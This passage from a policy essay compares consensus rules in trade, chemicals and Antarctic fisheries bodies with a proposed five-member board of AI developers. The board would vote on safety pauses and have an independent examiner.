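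The United States has raised its concern that the Appellate Body exceeded its powers, and some other members agree with parts of it. But no independent examiner has ruled on the concern, and a member can refuse appointments indefinitely without such a ruling, so the concern has been neither properly tested nor resolved. In ordinary trade disputes, panels still test the complaints, but a losing country can prevent a resolution. Since 2020, the EU, China and some other members have agreed to send appeals to arbitrators instead, but this helps only in disputes between countries that have joined the arrangement.

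A board of five AI developers could borrow negative consensus for its examiner's findings. If the examiner confirmed the danger in Proposal A, the finding would stand unless all five members rejected it, including the one that had raised the objection. This would make the examiner very powerful, so the members would care even more about who was appointed. If each appointment needed unanimity, one developer could keep the panel empty by blocking every candidate.

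The two chemicals treaties had a similar problem in 2025. Two countries blocked the Central and Eastern European region's nominations, and a vote within the region did not settle the dispute because Russia said nobody had agreed to hold one. Neither treaty's expert committee received new members from that region. AI developers could prevent this by keeping outgoing examiners in office until their successors arrive, or by letting a majority choose from a list drawn up by an outside scientific body. The model clause also limits the damage, because the board votes even if no report arrives.

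### Antarctic seas

The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources regulates fishing around Antarctica. Its scientific committee advises it, but its 27 members, including the EU, must reach consensus to adopt a measure. In 2009 the members committed to creating a network of marine protected areas, where they would restrict fishing and other activities. They have created only two of these areas, the second in the Ross Sea in 2016.

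Supporters first proposed some of the missing Antarctic marine protected areas in 2010 and shrank them in 2017 to win more votes, according to TRT World's *Another year, another failed Antarctic Ocean Commission meeting*. China and Russia still blocked them, citing fishing rights and doubts about compliance. In 2022, 25 of the commission's 27 members supported three new areas. The US State Department blamed Russia for repeatedly rejecting the best available science and called this an abuse of consensus, as quoted in The Independent's *Russia, China block plans for Antarctic marine protections*.

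The latest CCAMLR meeting ended on 30 October 2026 without agreement. China and Russia again blocked a proposal by Argentina and Chile to protect 456,000 square kilometres near the Antarctic Peninsula, an important feeding ground for whales, seals and penguins, according to UA.News' *CCAMLR fails to agree on marine protected areas and krill rules* (2026). China proposed its own protected area further east. It also wanted to limit the size and duration of protected areas and allow fishing inside them.

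Five proposed areas now await approval, according to a statement by conservation groups in The Ritz Herald's *Antarctic Commission Ends Hobart Meeting Without New Marine Protected Areas* (2026). Members will keep negotiating before next year's meeting. ABC Color's *Termina sin acuerdo la reunión en Tasmania para ampliar la protección* (2026) quotes Zac Goldsmith, a former British environment minister who campaigns for the areas and thinks the ten-year deadlock may be starting to break. This is possible, since China and Russia opposed the Ross Sea area for years before accepting it. But China's proposed definition could produce areas that protect very little.

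Krill, the small crustaceans that many Antarctic animals eat, show how much the effect of a consensus rule depends on the default.

| Proposal | If members don't agree | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Create a protected area near the Antarctic Peninsula | Fishing there stays legal | China and Russia blocked it in 2026 |
| Renew the rule that spread krill catches across several zones | The rule expires | It expired in 2024 |
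| Raise the limit on krill catches | The limit stays at 620,000 tonnes a year | Norway's proposal failed in 2026 |

The same rule therefore prevented a new restriction, ended an existing one and protected another. The conservation group WWF says the expiry led the fleet to reach the annual limit early, closing the fishery early in 2025 for the first time, according to Marine Technology News' *CCAMLR Talks End Without Consensus on Krill Fishing* (2025). The fishery closed early again in 2026. The model clause has the same weakness because its pauses end after 90 days unless renewed, although renewal needs only three votes.

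Scientists and governments raised the concern about the Antarctic Peninsula long ago, and Marine Technology News mentions more than 150 scientific studies that support protecting it. So members have examined the concern at length, but they haven't resolved it. Science alone can't settle who should give up fishing, but the consensus rule lets a country present a conflict of interests as doubt about the evidence. In 2025 two members rejected protection for a fragile seafloor habitat despite video evidence similar to what the commission had accepted for 11 other sites.

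### What is different about AI developers?

Most of these cases resemble Proposal B, because the objectors wanted an existing activity to continue. Norway's krill proposal is closer to Proposal A, and in that case the consensus rule kept a precaution in place. None of these bodies has had to decide whether one member may release a product that another member thinks could kill thousands of people.

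A board of five would also be much smaller, so a single objector would be 20 per cent of the vote, and two could block any decision that requires three-quarters. In Stockholm's 2015 vote, only 2 per cent of the votes cast were against the listing, so it offers little evidence of what would happen if two developers on the board opposed a pause, which could easily happen. A small board also has fewer members who are neutral in any given dispute, so it would need someone from outside to act as W3C's Director does.

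The small size has advantages too. The parties to the chemicals treaties normally meet every two years, and the Antarctic commission meets once a year. Five chief executives could meet within days, and could test a compromise and vote again several times in a month. They could also bargain over details more easily than 167 governments can.

Shared AI safety bodies would need to decide quickly. The Stockholm Convention's review committee spent ten years reviewing one group of industrial chemicals, short-chain chlorinated paraffins, before recommending a listing. Even W3C's nine months would be too long if, as Amodei says, the leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

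AI's fast pace might also make deadlocks shorter. Canada dropped its opposition to listing chrysotile only after its asbestos industry collapsed. An AI developer that vetoes a pause because it is ahead may fall behind within months and then want one. But the new leader would probably have the same reason to veto a pause.

The hardest difference to overcome is that, on an AI board, the developer and the objector may each have evidence they don't want rivals to see. By contrast, countries can check most of the research on asbestos or krill for themselves, and W3C's members could all read the proposed standard.

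The Stockholm Convention's ban on UV-328, a chemical that protects plastics from sunlight, shows the risk when an examiner has to rely on an industry's own account. An aviation industry association assured the committee that manufacturers were already replacing UV-328 in aircraft sealing tapes and adhesives, so the 2023 ban made no exception for this use. The association was wrong, and the chemical later turned up in products affecting nearly 4,000 planes. In 2025 the parties had to reopen a listing for the first time to add an exemption, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

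Each plane contained only 8 or 9 grams of UV-328, and the parties could correct the mistake two years later. If a developer wrongly assures an examiner that its model can't help someone make a biological weapon, the board may find out only after somebody has used the model to make one. The examiner should therefore test the important claims itself, even when the company seems honest and well informed.
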